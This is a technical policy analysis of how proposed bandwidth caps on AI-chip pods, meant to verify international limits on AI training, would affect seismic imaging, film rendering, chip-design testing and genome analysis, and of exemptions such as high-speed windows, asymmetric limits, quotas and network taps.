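Seismic imaging turns echoes from underground rock into pictures, mostly for companies looking for oil and gas. Like genome analysis, it starts from terabytes of data, but it does far more arithmetic on each byte. In one of its two main methods, machines that have worked independently for hours must also combine their results before any can continue, a step genome analysis lacks.

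### From echoes to a picture

In a survey at sea, a ship tows a sound source and long lines of receivers. The source sends a pulse down through the water, layers of rock reflect part of it, and the receivers record the returning waves for about ten seconds. The ship moves on and fires again. Each firing is a shot, and the data recorded from it is a shot record. *An Event-Driven Approach to Serverless Seismic Imaging in the Cloud* (Witte, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of shots as around 1,000 for a survey along a line and 100,000 for one that covers an area. A shot record ranges from a few megabytes to a few gigabytes, and a whole survey is typically several terabytes.

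One widely used way to make the picture is reverse time migration. It needs a velocity model, which is a grid of points covering the rock with an estimate of the speed of sound at each one. For every shot, the computer does four things:

1. It simulates the source's wave spreading through the model, one small time step after another.
2. It feeds the recorded echoes into the model at the receivers' positions and runs them backward in time, so that they travel back to where they came from.
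3. At every grid point, it multiplies the strengths of the two waves at the same moment and adds up the products over time. The waves coincide where the rock reflected the sound, so those points get large values.
4. It adds the resulting image to the images from all the other shots.

If Sᵢ is the source wave of shot i and Rᵢ the backward-running recorded wave, the image at point x is

I(x) = Σᵢ Σₜ Sᵢ(x, t) Rᵢ(x, t).

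Step 3 is awkward because the computer produces the source wave from first moment to last but the recorded wave from last to first. With a billion grid points at four bytes each, one snapshot of a wave takes 4 GB, and saving all 5,000 time steps would take 20 TB per shot. *Nodal Discontinuous Galerkin Simulations for Reverse-Time Migration on GPU Clusters* (2015) identifies slow storage as the usual bottleneck and avoids it by storing only values from the edges of the subvolumes, which fit in memory. *Seismic Modeling and Migration with Random Boundaries on the NEC SX-Aurora TSUBASA* (2022) keeps just the last two snapshots, 8 GB in total, and runs the source wave backward from them. This requires a third simulation but avoids storing the 20 TB. Under a cap, the choice of method could decide whether the work is possible, because 20 TB would take 44 hours to leave a pod even at Lucid Computing's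 125 MB/s.

Migration is only as good as its velocity model. Full-waveform inversion improves the model by repeating a cycle:

1. Simulate every shot through the current model and calculate what the receivers should have recorded.
2. Subtract what they did record.
3. Run the differences backward from the receivers and combine them with the source wave, much as in migration. This gives a correction for every grid point.
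4. Add up the corrections from all the shots.
5. Adjust the model and start again.

In symbols, inversion looks for the model m that makes

Φ(m) = ½ Σᵢ ‖F(m, qᵢ) − dᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where qᵢ is the source pulse of shot i, F(m, qᵢ) the simulated recording and dᵢ the real one. Each cycle, or iteration, replaces m with m − αg. Here α is a step size and g = Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ(F(m, qᵢ) − dᵢ) is the summed correction, with Jᵢ describing how the simulated recording would change if the speed at each point changed.

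Both methods need much more computation to produce a sharper picture, because finer detail requires higher sound frequencies. *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography* (2025) states that the computation is proportional to the fourth power of the frequency. Doubling the frequency halves the grid spacing in all three directions and halves the time step, so it takes sixteen times as much work.

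### Independent shots, tightly coupled waves

Each formula sums over independent shots, which makes the work across shots embarrassingly parallel. Simulating a single shot, however, is tightly coupled, because the wave at each point depends at every time step on the wave at neighbouring points. If a shot is too big or too slow for one GPU, the program splits the volume into subvolumes, gives one to each GPU, and has the GPUs exchange edge data after every step.

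Suppose the billion-point model is a cube with 1,000 points on each side, and eight GPUs process one shot in ten minutes, which is at the fast end of the "minutes to hours" that Witte and colleagues give for a three-dimensional shot. With three simulations of 5,000 steps each, the GPUs take 25 steps per second. In that paper's simulations, each update uses values up to four points away in each direction, so 1,000 × 1,000 × 4 values, or 16 MB, must cross every cut through the cube each way at each step. At 25 steps per second, that is 400 MB/s each way.

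This is a trivial amount of data to move inside a node. If one of the cuts fell between two pods, the shot would run at less than a third of its full speed under Lucid's cap, and a ten-minute shot would take about three weeks under Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s cap.

An operator can avoid this by keeping each shot inside one pod. If the source wave is reconstructed instead of stored, a shot needs about six arrays the size of the grid, or 24 GB, which fits on a single large GPU. Doubling the frequency raises that to 192 GB, or three H100s, and doubling it again raises it to 1.5 TB, or about 20 H100s, which is still well within a pod of 128. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap applies to each node, and their test nodes had only 160 GB of GPU memory, so even the 192 GB shot would have to be split across nodes and send data over the capped link.

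### Imaging on machines that cannot talk to each other

Two experiments on rented cloud machines support the claim that shots need no links between them. In the first, Witte and colleagues used a standard test model, a two-dimensional slice of rock with about 20.6 million grid points and 1,348 shots. Amazon's batch service started a separate machine for each shot, and the machines could not communicate with each other. Each one downloaded its shot record, computed a correction, uploaded it to cloud storage and shut down. Small on-demand programs then added up the corrections, up to ten at a time, and updated the image. Thirty iterations of 80 randomly chosen shots each produced the finished image.

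The computing time per shot hardly changed as the number of machines rose from one to 128. Starting the machines took several minutes at each iteration, often longer than the computing, so the team recommends the approach for shots that take hours. A hundred shots cost $1.80. On a fixed cluster of 100 machines, those that finished early would have sat idle until the slowest was done, adding about 60% to the bill. Interruptible machines, which the provider can take back at short notice, typically cost a third to a half as much as guaranteed ones. The team estimates that its design could cut costs by up to a factor of ten compared with a fixed cluster rented at full price. This doesn't show that the cloud is cheaper than a supercomputer that a company owns and keeps busy.

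The second experiment, in *Serverless seismic imaging in the cloud* (Witte, Louboutin and colleagues, 2019), ran 1,500 independent jobs on Microsoft's cloud to image a three-dimensional volume of 171 million grid points. Each job used two machines that exchanged edges, because the source wave did not fit in one machine's memory. A job took 119 minutes on average, and the paper reports a total cost of $10,750 and about 30 hours on 100 machines. Those totals match one machine per job. If both machines ran for the full 119 minutes, the cost and duration would be twice the reported figures.

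Other seismic calculations run well on interruptible machines. *On the implementation of large-scale integral operators with modern HPC solutions* (2020) projects that one such calculation would cost $3,914 on guaranteed machines and about $1,000 to $1,200 on interruptible ones, depending on how often the provider takes them back.

These machines, however, had good connections to storage and used them heavily. In the first experiment, each correction was about 82 MB at four bytes per point and took about 250 seconds to compute, or 330 KB/s per machine. If 128 GPUs in a pod each produced corrections at that rate and uploaded them separately, the pod would need 42 MB/s, more than 300 times the strictest cap. The second experiment wrote about 1 TB of partial images to make a final image of less than 700 MB. A pod would send much less data if it added up its partial results and uploaded only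 the sum.

### A survey under the three caps

A three-dimensional inversion using the same billion-point model and 10,000 shots of 500 MB each would involve 5 TB in all. At 80 GPU-minutes per shot, 2,048 GPUs would take about 6.5 hours for each iteration over the whole survey and about eight days for 30 iterations, or 400,000 GPU-hours. *The upper mantle of Europe and Western Asia* (2026) happens to report the same figure for a real inversion, which used older GPUs and earthquake recordings to map the rock beneath a whole region.

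At the end of each iteration, every pod sends out one 4 GB correction. Ordinary servers outside the pods add the corrections together, and every pod receives the new 4 GB model. A pod can't start the next iteration until the model arrives, so this exchange adds directly to the running time. The table assumes that each group of GPUs loads its share of the shot records once, starts computing as they arrive, and keeps them for later iterations.

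| Cap | GPUs sharing it | Loading the group's shot records | Exchange at each iteration | Time for 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 8 days |
| 125 KB/s | 128 | 29 days | 18 hours | 59 days |
| 1 MB/s | 2 | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 11 days |
| 1 MB/s | 72 | 2 days | 2.2 hours | 13 days |
| 125 MB/s | 72 | 23 minutes | 1 minute | 8 days |

Lucid's limit would barely slow the processing of this survey, although its inference-only rule would prohibit the job. The 1 MB/s cap would slow it by a third to a half. Under the strictest cap, the job would take seven times as long, and about half of that time would be spent loading the records. Each pod's share of the records is 312 GB, less than half the size of the Llama model that Scher and Thiergart would allow through in one of their high-speed periods. If inspectors also allowed the records in during such a period, the inversion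 would take about 30 days.

Reverse time migration makes only one pass over the survey, so it gains nothing from keeping the records afterward. The pod of 128 GPUs would need 29 days to load the records for a calculation that takes 6.5 hours. On a 72-GPU node limited to 1 MB/s, the same pass would take two days. The two-GPU node and Lucid's rack could fetch their records as fast as they needed them.

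How much a cap hurts inversion also depends on how much computing goes into each correction. Doubling the frequency multiplies the computing by 16 and the size of the correction by only eight, so under the strictest cap the pods would spend 42% of each iteration computing instead of 27%. More efficient methods can make a cap hurt more. The regional study used mini-batches, which include only some of the recordings in each iteration, and this cut the computing per iteration about tenfold. With a tenth of the shots, an iteration in the example would need 39 minutes of computing, but the correction would still be 4 GB. The pods would then run at 97% of full speed under a cap of 125 MB/s, 23% at 1 MB/s and under 4% at 125 KB/s.

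Mini-batches can also make the whole inversion small enough for one pod. *The upper mantle of Europe and Western Asia* reports a total saving of around 20-fold. A simulation grid tailored to each wave contributed a factor of about five, which leaves a factor of roughly four from mini-batches. A similar fourfold saving in the example would let a single pod of 128 GPUs finish in about a month without sending corrections to other pods. The pod would need to hold all 5 TB of records, which would take 11 hours to load at 125 MB/s, but 58 days at 1 MB/s and 15 months at 125 KB/s.

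Operators could also shrink the corrections. A wave from one shot reaches only part of the survey area in the recording time. In the two-dimensional experiment, Witte and colleagues simulated about 37% of the model's width for each shot. If each pod took neighbouring shots, its correction would cover only the part of the model that waves from those shots reached.

### A resemblance to training

Inversion has the same mathematical form as neural network training, as Witte and colleagues point out, but it does far more computing between exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, would require each copy of the model to send and receive about 1.3 TB every ten seconds or so. In the seismic example, each pod sends 4 GB and receives 4 GB every 6.5 hours, an average data rate about 800,000 times lower.

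Inversion looks much more like DiLoCo, with long stretches of separate work between exchanges. One 4 GB correction sent at 1 MB/s would trigger the hourly alarm in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. An inspector who saw only the volume and timing of the traffic would have trouble telling a seismic company from a developer secretly training a small model. The company would probably have to declare the work and let somebody check it, and so lose some of the privacy that makes caps attractive.

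### Why oil companies still buy fast networks

Oil companies own machines with some of the fastest networks available, which may seem odd if shots are independent. The Italian company Eni (2026) started up its HPC7 supercomputer in June. It has 3,480 nodes with four AMD accelerators each, linked by a network that runs at 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second, and it ranked sixth in the world on the TOP500 list. ExxonMobil has chosen a similar design for Discovery 6, which HPE also builds. HPE (2025) announced that the machine would have 4,032 Nvidia accelerators and four times the computing and network performance of its predecessor. Exxon wants it for 4D seismic imaging, which repeats a survey of the same field to show how the oil and gas have moved.

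One likely reason is that these machines do more than seismic imaging. Eni also lists simulating carbon dioxide flow in underground storage, simulating plasma behavior in fusion reactors, and its own AI projects. Fluid and plasma simulations are usually tightly coupled. In July, Eni (2026) offered partners access to its supercomputers for AI models and other demanding work. A company that doesn't know what its machine will run in three years has good reason to buy a network that suits almost any workload.

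A company can also spread one very large shot over more nodes to finish it sooner, but this works well only with fast links. When Witte and colleagues split a single shot between 16 machines with 100-gigabit connections, it ran 11.3 times as fast as on one. With a different type of machine and connections of up to 25 gigabits, the speedup was only 7.2 times.

The network also carries traffic to and from storage. At the assumed speed, one HPC7 node would take 20 minutes on a shot from the worked example. A program that saved the whole source wave would have to write 20 TB to shared disks and read it back, which would take 27 minutes even at 25 GB/s. The fast network therefore reduces the need to rewrite older programs that rely heavily on storage.

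At least one large seismic company has given up its supercomputers. PGS, which runs surveys and processes the data, replaced its Cray machines in Houston, which had 202,000 cores, with virtual machines rented from Google, according to TGS. PGS first tried moving its existing programs without redesigning them, and reports that this failed on both cost and ease of use. According to TGS (2022), the redesigned system keeps its data in ordinary cloud storage, because the fast shared file systems of supercomputers would have cost too much at that scale, and regularly saves its progress so that interrupted jobs can resume. In autumn 2022, the company ran 1.2 million virtual processors at once. This is good evidence that commercial seismic work can do without a supercomputer's network, but all the machines could still reach storage at ordinary data-center speeds.

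PGS did this on ordinary processors, which a cap on AI chips would probably not cover. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras also runs full-waveform inversion on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, according to AWS promotional material. Eni's and Exxon's machines use the kind of accelerators that an agreement would target. If a cap applied to them, the companies could keep the tightly coupled work on whatever uncapped machines they had and rent ordinary processors for the shots. The experiment on Microsoft's cloud gives a rough idea of the price. It used only ordinary processors, and one migrated image of a volume 10 kilometres square and 3.3 kilometres deep cost between $10,750 and about $21,500 at 2019 prices.

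## Would film rendering and chip-design testing notice a cap?

Film studios and chip designers run huge numbers of independent jobs that read from shared storage. They do most of this work on ordinary processors, so a cap on AI chips would probably not affect it. But rendering has begun to move to GPUs, and if a full pod of 128 GPUs did the rendering, sending out the finished images alone would usually take more than the 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart propose.

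### Frames, layers and light samples

A computer-animated film is a sequence of still frames, usually 24 per second. To render a frame, a program follows simulated rays of light through a digital scene to work out the color of every pixel. By then artists have fixed the position of every character, object and lamp, so no frame needs the result of the one before it. Studios can divide the work further by rendering a character, the background and the smoke as separate layers and combining them afterwards. They can also divide up the light paths for each pixel, because its color is a Monte Carlo estimate, the average of many randomly chosen paths.

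SheepIt is a volunteer farm whose members render each other's projects on home computers. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the service sends frames to different machines, and can also split a frame into up to 36 tiles or divide its light samples among machines. Each piece still needs the whole scene, because a ray that starts in one tile may bounce off an object in another. If an operator spread 16 tiles over 16 pods, the scene would have to cross 16 pod boundaries instead of one.

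Simulating fire or water is a separate job that comes before rendering, and each instant of a simulation does depend on the previous one. Wētā FX, the New Zealand studio behind the *Avatar* films, runs many of its fire simulations on a single machine with a lot of memory. It spread the largest, including an exploding factory ship and a 300-metre-tall fire tornado, over several machines, according to befores & afters' *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026). Simulations of that size are tightly coupled and would have to stay inside one pod.

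### A volunteer farm that ran short of bandwidth

SheepIt's projects are small enough for home internet connections, but in December 2017 the farm regularly had over 600 machines connected and was running out of bandwidth. It replaced a server connection of 250 megabits (31 MB) per second with one four times as fast. The old connection provided about 50 KB/s per machine, roughly 50 times what each GPU in a full pod would get under Scher and Thiergart's cap.

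Later figures give a better estimate. SheepIt's *200 million rendered frames!* (2022) reports 1,708 years of total rendering time, or about 4.5 minutes per frame, and at least 110 TB of traffic a month from its main server and the mirrors that hold copies of its files. The farm rendered its latest 50 million frames in about 14 months, so each frame accounted for roughly 30 MB of traffic. At 4.5 minutes per frame, that is about 110 KB/s for each machine.

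Much of this traffic probably comes from sending the same project to many volunteers. An average project had about 450 frames, and SheepIt limited projects to 500 MB at the time. If a pod loaded each project once and shared it among its GPUs, the input would be at most about 1 MB per frame. The finished picture would then be larger than the input, at perhaps 3 MB for a compressed high-definition image.

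SheepIt has since had to raise its project size limit to 2 GB to fit larger scenes (*Increase project size*, 2024), but the farm still advises against fluid simulations because their files are usually too big.

Commercial farms also handle many short jobs. Fox Renderfarm (2025) counted more than 390 million frames and 193 billion seconds of rendering in a year, or about eight minutes per frame.

### The data behind an *Avatar* film

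Wētā used about 1.25 billion processor-hours to render its final shots for *Avatar: Fire and Ash*. The data took up 140 PB of disk space and grew by 200 to 250 TB a day. These figures come from an article sponsored by AMD, which made the processors.

The data each frame needs has to be estimated from those totals. The Art of VFX's *Avatar*, an interview with the film's supervisors, puts Wētā's shots at 178 minutes. About 40% of the film runs at 48 frames per second, according to fxguide's *From capture to compute*, and the film is in stereo, with one image for each eye. That makes roughly 720,000 images, which average 1,700 processor-hours and 195 GB of stored data each, or about 31 KB/s per processor. At that rate, a pod of 16 servers with 100 cores each would need 50 MB/s.

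This estimate could be too high or too low. The 140 PB includes old versions and simulation files that the final renders never read, but a renderer may read the same scene file many times. The previous film, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, suggests a lower figure. Wētā FX gives its total data as 18.5 PB, and the studio's supervisor says it took more computing than *Fire and Ash*, so its data rate would be at most 4 KB/s per processor, or 7 MB/s for the same pod. Either the newer film used far more data relative to its computing, or the studio counted storage differently.

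The pod's 7 to 50 MB/s would fit under Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s cap. Under the strictest cap, the pod would run at 2% of full speed at most. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s cap applies to each server, and a 100-core server under it would run at between a third of full speed and full speed.

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. The Spinoff reports that Wētā rented so many computers from Amazon for *The Way of Water* that it used up the capacity available in Australia and had Singapore on standby. The studio averaged around 500 versions of each shot, according to Data Center Dynamics. A pod that kept a scene between versions would need to receive only the changes.

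### When every frame brings new data

Keeping a scene in local storage works well for traditional animation. In *Pixar's Elemental Lays Foundation for AI Powered Workflow* (Pennington, 2023), Eric Bermender, who runs Pixar's data center, explains that when Buzz Lightyear walks across a room, the shape files and surface patterns stay the same from frame to frame and the program only bends them. Because the files don't change, the render farm can load them once.

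The characters in Pixar's 2023 film *Elemental* are made of fire, water and air. The studio simulated them afresh for every frame, so it could no longer cache them, and the film's data footprint was six times that of *Soul*, an earlier film with a few such characters. The footprint peaked at nearly 2 PB, compared with 300 to 500 TB for other recent films, according to an article in the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres that promotes Pixar's storage supplier. Dividing 2 PB by the film's nearly 150,000 simulated frames gives about 13 GB per frame.

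Pixar used 153,000 processor cores, according to CRN's *Pixar’s ‘Elemental’ Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says*. If it had divided them into 96 pods of 16 servers each, moving a total of 2 PB into the pods once would have taken over five years at 125 KB/s per pod, about 15 days at 1 MB/s per server, or about two days at 125 MB/s per pod.

The table shows what would happen on GPUs. For film, it assumes an hour of GPU time per frame and a finished image of 53 MB, the uncompressed size of a 4K picture with two bytes for each of three colors. In the first film row, a 50 GB scene serves a 120-frame shot, or 420 MB per frame. In the next, the pod already holds everything it needs.

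| Job | Data in per frame | Data out per frame | 125 KB/s, 128 GPUs | 1 MB/s, 2 GPUs | 1 MB/s, 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepIt, as run | 30 MB | included | 0.9% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| SheepIt, each project loaded once | 1 MB | 3 MB | 9% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Film, scene loaded for each shot | 420 MB | 53 MB | 0.8% | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Film, scene already in the pod | almost none | 53 MB | 7% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
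| Film, new simulation in every frame | 13 GB | 53 MB | 0.03% | 14% | 0.4% | 48% |

The percentages are shares of full speed, and the last column again leaves out Lucid's inference-only rule. The SheepIt rows use the average time on volunteers' machines, but a data-center GPU would usually be faster and so need more bandwidth.

Under the strictest cap, a pod that already held all the input data could send out finished frames as fast as it rendered them only if each frame took at least 15 hours of GPU time. Some *Avatar* frames might take that long, but hardly any commercial ones would.

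The table also leaves out a problem with deadlines. Bermender says that animators send scenes to the farm at the end of the day and need the results by morning. A 50 GB scene would take seven minutes to load at 125 MB/s, but 14 hours at 1 MB/s and 4.6 days at 125 KB/s. Even if the two-GPU node kept its chips fully busy over a month, it could still miss the next morning's deadline.

The pod could simulate characters itself and render them without sending the simulation data out. It would have to store the simulation for later versions or rerun it each time. The 4 TB of fast storage in Lucid's pod would hold about 300 frames at 13 GB each, or less than 13 seconds of film.

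### Which rendering needs a capped chip

Many film scenes used to be too large for GPUs. A ray can reach any object, so the chip needs quick access to the whole scene. If a scene doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, the program can use memory in the server or in other GPUs in the same pod, though it will run more slowly. Using memory in another pod would send traffic over the capped link throughout the render.

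VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) quotes Dylan Sisson of Pixar's RenderMan group, who says that ten years ago GPUs lacked the memory for production frames. He now expects 99% of Pixar's shots to fit on Nvidia's newest cards. The exceptions include the first *Toy Story 5* shots with 50 Buzz Lightyears and 50 toy horses, which crashed both the software and the computers.

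Pixar's render farm still runs on ordinary processors, according to AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026). *Toy Story 5* was the studio's first feature to use XPU, a new version of its renderer, for final frames. XPU can combine processors with Nvidia GPUs, and Pixar's *RenderMan Art & Science Fair 2025* (2025) describes a 72-second opening rendered entirely with XPU.

Pixar's benchmarks give a rough estimate of how much rendering speed it would lose without GPUs. Using processors and GPUs together, XPU rendered a *Toy Story 5* sequence up to four times as fast as the old renderer. On processors alone it was up to twice as fast, so removing the GPUs would roughly halve its speed. On a simpler test scene, XPU was ten times as fast with two GPUs and three times as fast without them, so it would lose about two-thirds of its speed. Pixar supplied these figures, and AMD, which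 sells the processors, did not verify them.

Studios might not have to give up GPUs. Scher and Thiergart note that the export-control definition that would exempt most ordinary processors would also exempt most GPUs not intended for data centers. The exemption would cover the gaming cards that SheepIt's volunteers use and probably the older workstation cards in Pixar's benchmark. It is less clear whether it would cover the newest cards, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation includes both graphics cards and data-center AI chips. Studios also have little reason to want an H100, which lacks the ray-tracing circuits of Nvidia's graphics cards. A cap would mainly hurt studios that rent time at shared centers where every GPU is an AI chip.

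### Testing a chip before it exists

A chip begins as code that describes what its circuits should do. Before paying a factory to make it, engineers simulate the chip, run short programs on it and check the results. A change that fixes one fault may cause another, so they repeat all the tests as the design changes. Each repeat is called a regression run and often happens overnight or over a weekend. AWS warns that a failure that goes unnoticed over a weekend can add days to the schedule.

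No test depends on another's result, so engineers can run as many at once as they have processors. Arm, whose processor designs are in most smartphones, is the best-documented case of this in the cloud. Haas, then an Arm executive, announced in *Arm Moves Production-Level EDA to the Cloud with the Help of AWS* that the company would move most of its chip-design computing to Amazon and cut its own computing capacity by 80%. He put the gain in throughput at up to tenfold, while MCADCafe's *AWS and Arm Demonstrate Production-Scale Electronic Design Automation in the Cloud*, a copy of Amazon's press release, reports a sixfold improvement. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says Arm has scaled up to 350,000 cores. All three companies have an interest in making the move look good.

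Arm's engineers can use interruptible AWS machines, which suit short, easily repeated tests. Arm's original cloud system did not suit the longer steps of chip design, and Cadence describes a separate system that Arm built for those.

### Thousands of small files

The processors running a regression hardly need links to each other, but they all need the same files. A test may open thousands of small files, such as pieces of the design, software libraries and settings, and often has to wait for one before requesting the next. Latency, the delay before each file starts to arrive, can then matter more than the total number of bytes.

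Suppose a test opens 10,000 files of 4 KB each, one after another, and then computes for five minutes. With a delay of half a millisecond per file, the test spends five seconds waiting. If the storage is in a distant city and each file takes 20 milliseconds, the wait is over three minutes. The files total only 40 MB, so a link with more bandwidth would barely help.

A cap adds its own delay, because a slower link takes longer to deliver each file. A 4 KB file takes 32 milliseconds at 125 KB/s, 4 milliseconds at 1 MB/s and about 0.03 milliseconds at 125 MB/s. A single test would wait more than five minutes under the strictest cap, 40 seconds under the middle one and a third of a second under Lucid's. If 1,600 tests started together in one pod and each fetched its own copy, the 64 GB crossing the boundary would take almost six days at 125 KB/s and under nine minutes at 125 MB/s.

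The remedy is to copy the files into the pod once for each new version of the design. If the design and software come to 2 GB, the copy takes 4.4 hours at 125 KB/s, 33 minutes at 1 MB/s and 16 seconds at 125 MB/s. Under the strictest cap, the copy would take up much of the night, though an operator could shorten it by sending only the files that had changed.

Results can also exceed the cap. The 1,600 cores would finish about five tests per second, and if each test returned a 5 MB log, the pod would send out 27 MB/s. Returning logs only for the 1% of tests that failed would cut this to 270 KB/s, still twice the strictest cap. But an engineer can usually repeat a failed test exactly by starting its random numbers from the same seed. The pod could therefore send back only the test's name and seed, in a few hundred bytes, and the engineer could rerun the test on an ordinary computer outside.

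Little of this work would compete for capped chips. Arm runs its simulations on Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors, and chip designers also use ordinary processors for other checks. In 2019, AMD used 4,140 cores on Microsoft's cloud to check whether the layout of a GPU with 13.2 billion transistors met the factory's geometric rules. Two complete passes took about 19 hours, according to insideHPC's *AMD Verifies Vega20 GPU in Record Time on Azure* (2019).

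For tests too long to simulate, designers use rewirable chips called field-programmable gate arrays. 3D InCites (2026) reports that simulators and similar tools manage a few billion clock cycles at best, while designers of AI chips now need trillions. If designers moved their regression runs to AI chips, the tests would run faster and need more bandwidth for logs. The files for each new version of the design would be no larger, but waiting 4.4 hours for them would leave much more expensive chips idle.

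## Could a cap be designed to let the data through?

Scher and Thiergart want exceptions to their own cap because Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load into a pod at 125 KB/s. The looser caps shorten the wait but do not remove it. The same model would take more than nine days at 1 MB/s, and the six-trillion-parameter model that Lucid Computing used to size its pod would take 13 hours at 125 MB/s.

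So even the AI work that caps should leave alone has a problem staging data. The proposals include several workarounds, most of which scientists could use too. But any exception lets a dishonest operator move more data, so the verifier (the government or inspectorate that checks compliance) has to compensate in some other way.

### High-speed windows

The high-speed periods that Scher and Thiergart propose, perhaps one every 48 hours, could be short. At 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, Llama's 810 GB would transfer in about 16 seconds if the storage at both ends were fast enough.

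A pod that analyzes genomes would need a much longer window. At the speed NIG measured, 128 H100s would finish about 1,250 genomes in 48 hours. At 50 GB per genome, the raw data come to 62 TB. The link could carry the data for one genome per second, so the window would have to last about 21 minutes. Slower disks would lengthen the window, so the table also shows its length if each of the pod's 16 nodes can write only 1.1 GB/s, the speed at which NIG's server could read from its data disks.

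| Pod of 128 H100s, working for 48 hours | At NIG's speed | At NVIDIA's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes analyzed | 1,250 | 8,000 |
| Raw data | 62 TB | 400 TB |
| Window, if the link sets the pace | 21 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Window, if the disks set the pace | 1 hour | 6.3 hours |
| Storage needed in each node | 3.9 TB | 25 TB |

With such a window the pod could run at full speed, while under the cap alone it would reach at most 0.03% of that. Few laboratories would need this much data. For example, a sequencing machine that reads one genome an hour produces 2.4 TB in 48 hours, which would take 48 seconds to load.

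Windows suit work that can wait. The genome of a critically ill patient might arrive just after a window closed and wait two days for the next one, and a weather forecast that starts from two-day-old observations is not much use. Windows would only partly suit seismic inversion, because the shot records could come in during a window but the pods would have to exchange corrections over the slow link every few hours.

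The amount of data these windows admit is a problem for the verifier. At 125 KB/s, a pod could receive 21.6 GB in 48 hours. A window just long enough for Llama admits 37 times that, and the shorter genome window admits about 2,900 times as much. The timing offers some protection, because pods that train a model together need to exchange data far more often than every two days. The verifier would also have to check each window against the schedule, and a data center with 100,000 accelerators, or about 780 pods, would open about 390 windows a day. Scher and Thiergart expect that suitable switches could be ready in under two years, and note that plugging and unplugging cables would work in the meantime.

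### Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data

Scher and Thiergart would ideally set separate caps on data entering and leaving a pod, based on what the operator says the pod is doing. Their estimates for text differ fivefold between reading and writing. They also suggest restricting only the data that leaves a pod, so that models could take in images and video but answer in text.

Genome analysis also takes in far more data than it produces, with 50 GB going in and perhaps 1 GB coming out. If the verifier raised the incoming limit to the 360 MB/s that a full pod needs at NIG's speed and left the outgoing limit at 125 KB/s, the pod could send out 17 MB per genome. That is plenty for a short list of medically relevant variants, but a pod that had to send out the full 1 GB list would run at under 2% of full speed. Raising the outgoing limit to about 7 MB/s would fix this. Rendering and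 AI weather forecasting need a higher limit on outgoing data than on incoming data, since their finished images and forecasts are often much larger than their inputs.

Raising only the limit on incoming data weakens the cap less than raising the limits in both directions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model only brings data in, whereas joint training sends data both ways. A generous incoming limit would still let a violator bring in far more data than text inference needs.

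Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, though for a different purpose, which is to make it harder to steal a model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centers built around data diodes, devices that physically allow data through in one direction only. One way to build an asymmetric cap would be to put a diode on a fast incoming link and pair it with a slow outgoing link.

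### Counting bytes by the hour or the week

Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider their prototype's hourly alarm, set at 2 GB, more reliable than its alarm for momentary speed because the monitor can miss short bursts between readings.

If the verifier kept only the total, operators could send data as fast as the cable allowed and then stop. The length of the accounting period would matter a great deal. Two gigabytes an hour is the same average as 336 GB a week, but under the hourly total, a researcher whose single task needs 60 GB would have to spread the transfer over 30 hours. Under the weekly total, the data could arrive in about five seconds.

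A quota of this kind removes the waiting, but it does not help a workload that needs more data than the quota allows. Two H100s analyzing genomes at NIG's speed need about 20 GB an hour, ten times the prototype's hourly total, and changing the accounting period alone would not raise that total.

Long periods also make violations harder to detect. The low-communication training run in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment moved about 100 GB, so a weekly cap of 336 GB would not have flagged it. The experiment was tiny, so it gives a reason for caution about long periods but doesn't show which period would be right.

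### Storage inside the pod

Windows and quotas help only if the pod has enough storage for the data. The 4 TB of fast storage in Lucid Computing's example pod would hold 80 genomes. That would keep its 72 GPUs busy for about five and a half hours at NIG's speed and for less than an hour at NVIDIA's, so a window every 48 hours would leave them idle most of the time.

The same 4 TB is ample for work that reuses its data, such as AlphaFold 3's database searches or repeated tests on one stretch of the UK Biobank's table of variants.

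More storage would weaken Lucid's protection against forbidden training. In one of the brief's estimates, the slowdown is about 7,800-fold counting only the 13.5 TB of memory on the chips, but about 1,500-fold counting all 30.5 TB of the pod's fast memory. A terabyte of disk should help a violator less, because disks are slower than memory. But the genome pod in the table would need 62 TB or more, and the brief has no estimate for that much.

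Lucid's calculations are for models too large for one pod. Extra disks might matter less under Scher and Thiergart's cap, where the concern is many pods that each hold a whole model.

### Checking the data instead of slowing them down

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. The operator would send the model to the server, the verifier would confirm that it was approved, and the server would pass it on to the pod.

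This could work well for public scientific data. The verifier would calculate a file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the published version. The human reference genome and protein databases could enter pods this way at full speed. A patient's DNA reads or an oil company's shot records have no published version, so the server could confirm that such a file had the right format but not that it contained what the operator claimed. Hospitals and companies would also have to pass confidential files through equipment that a rival government might control.

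Another option is to record the traffic but leave its contents with the operator. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes devices that copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it and record the time, the addressing information and a hash of the contents. The operator must produce the contents if the verifier later asks about a particular record. Taps on the links to storage would show which datasets the chips had read and which models they had loaded. Cankaya estimates that taps at the outer edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, and that taps on the much faster links inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, but securing it against two parties who distrust each other is still a partly unsolved problem.

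For a genome pod, a 1.5% overhead would be small in return for a fast connection. Disclosure and record-keeping would be larger burdens. The pod in the table takes in at least 62 TB every two days, and the operator would have to keep all of it until the verifier could no longer ask for it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, proposes that the verifier examine only random samples, in rooms with no outside network connection. This would limit what could leak and keep the cost down.

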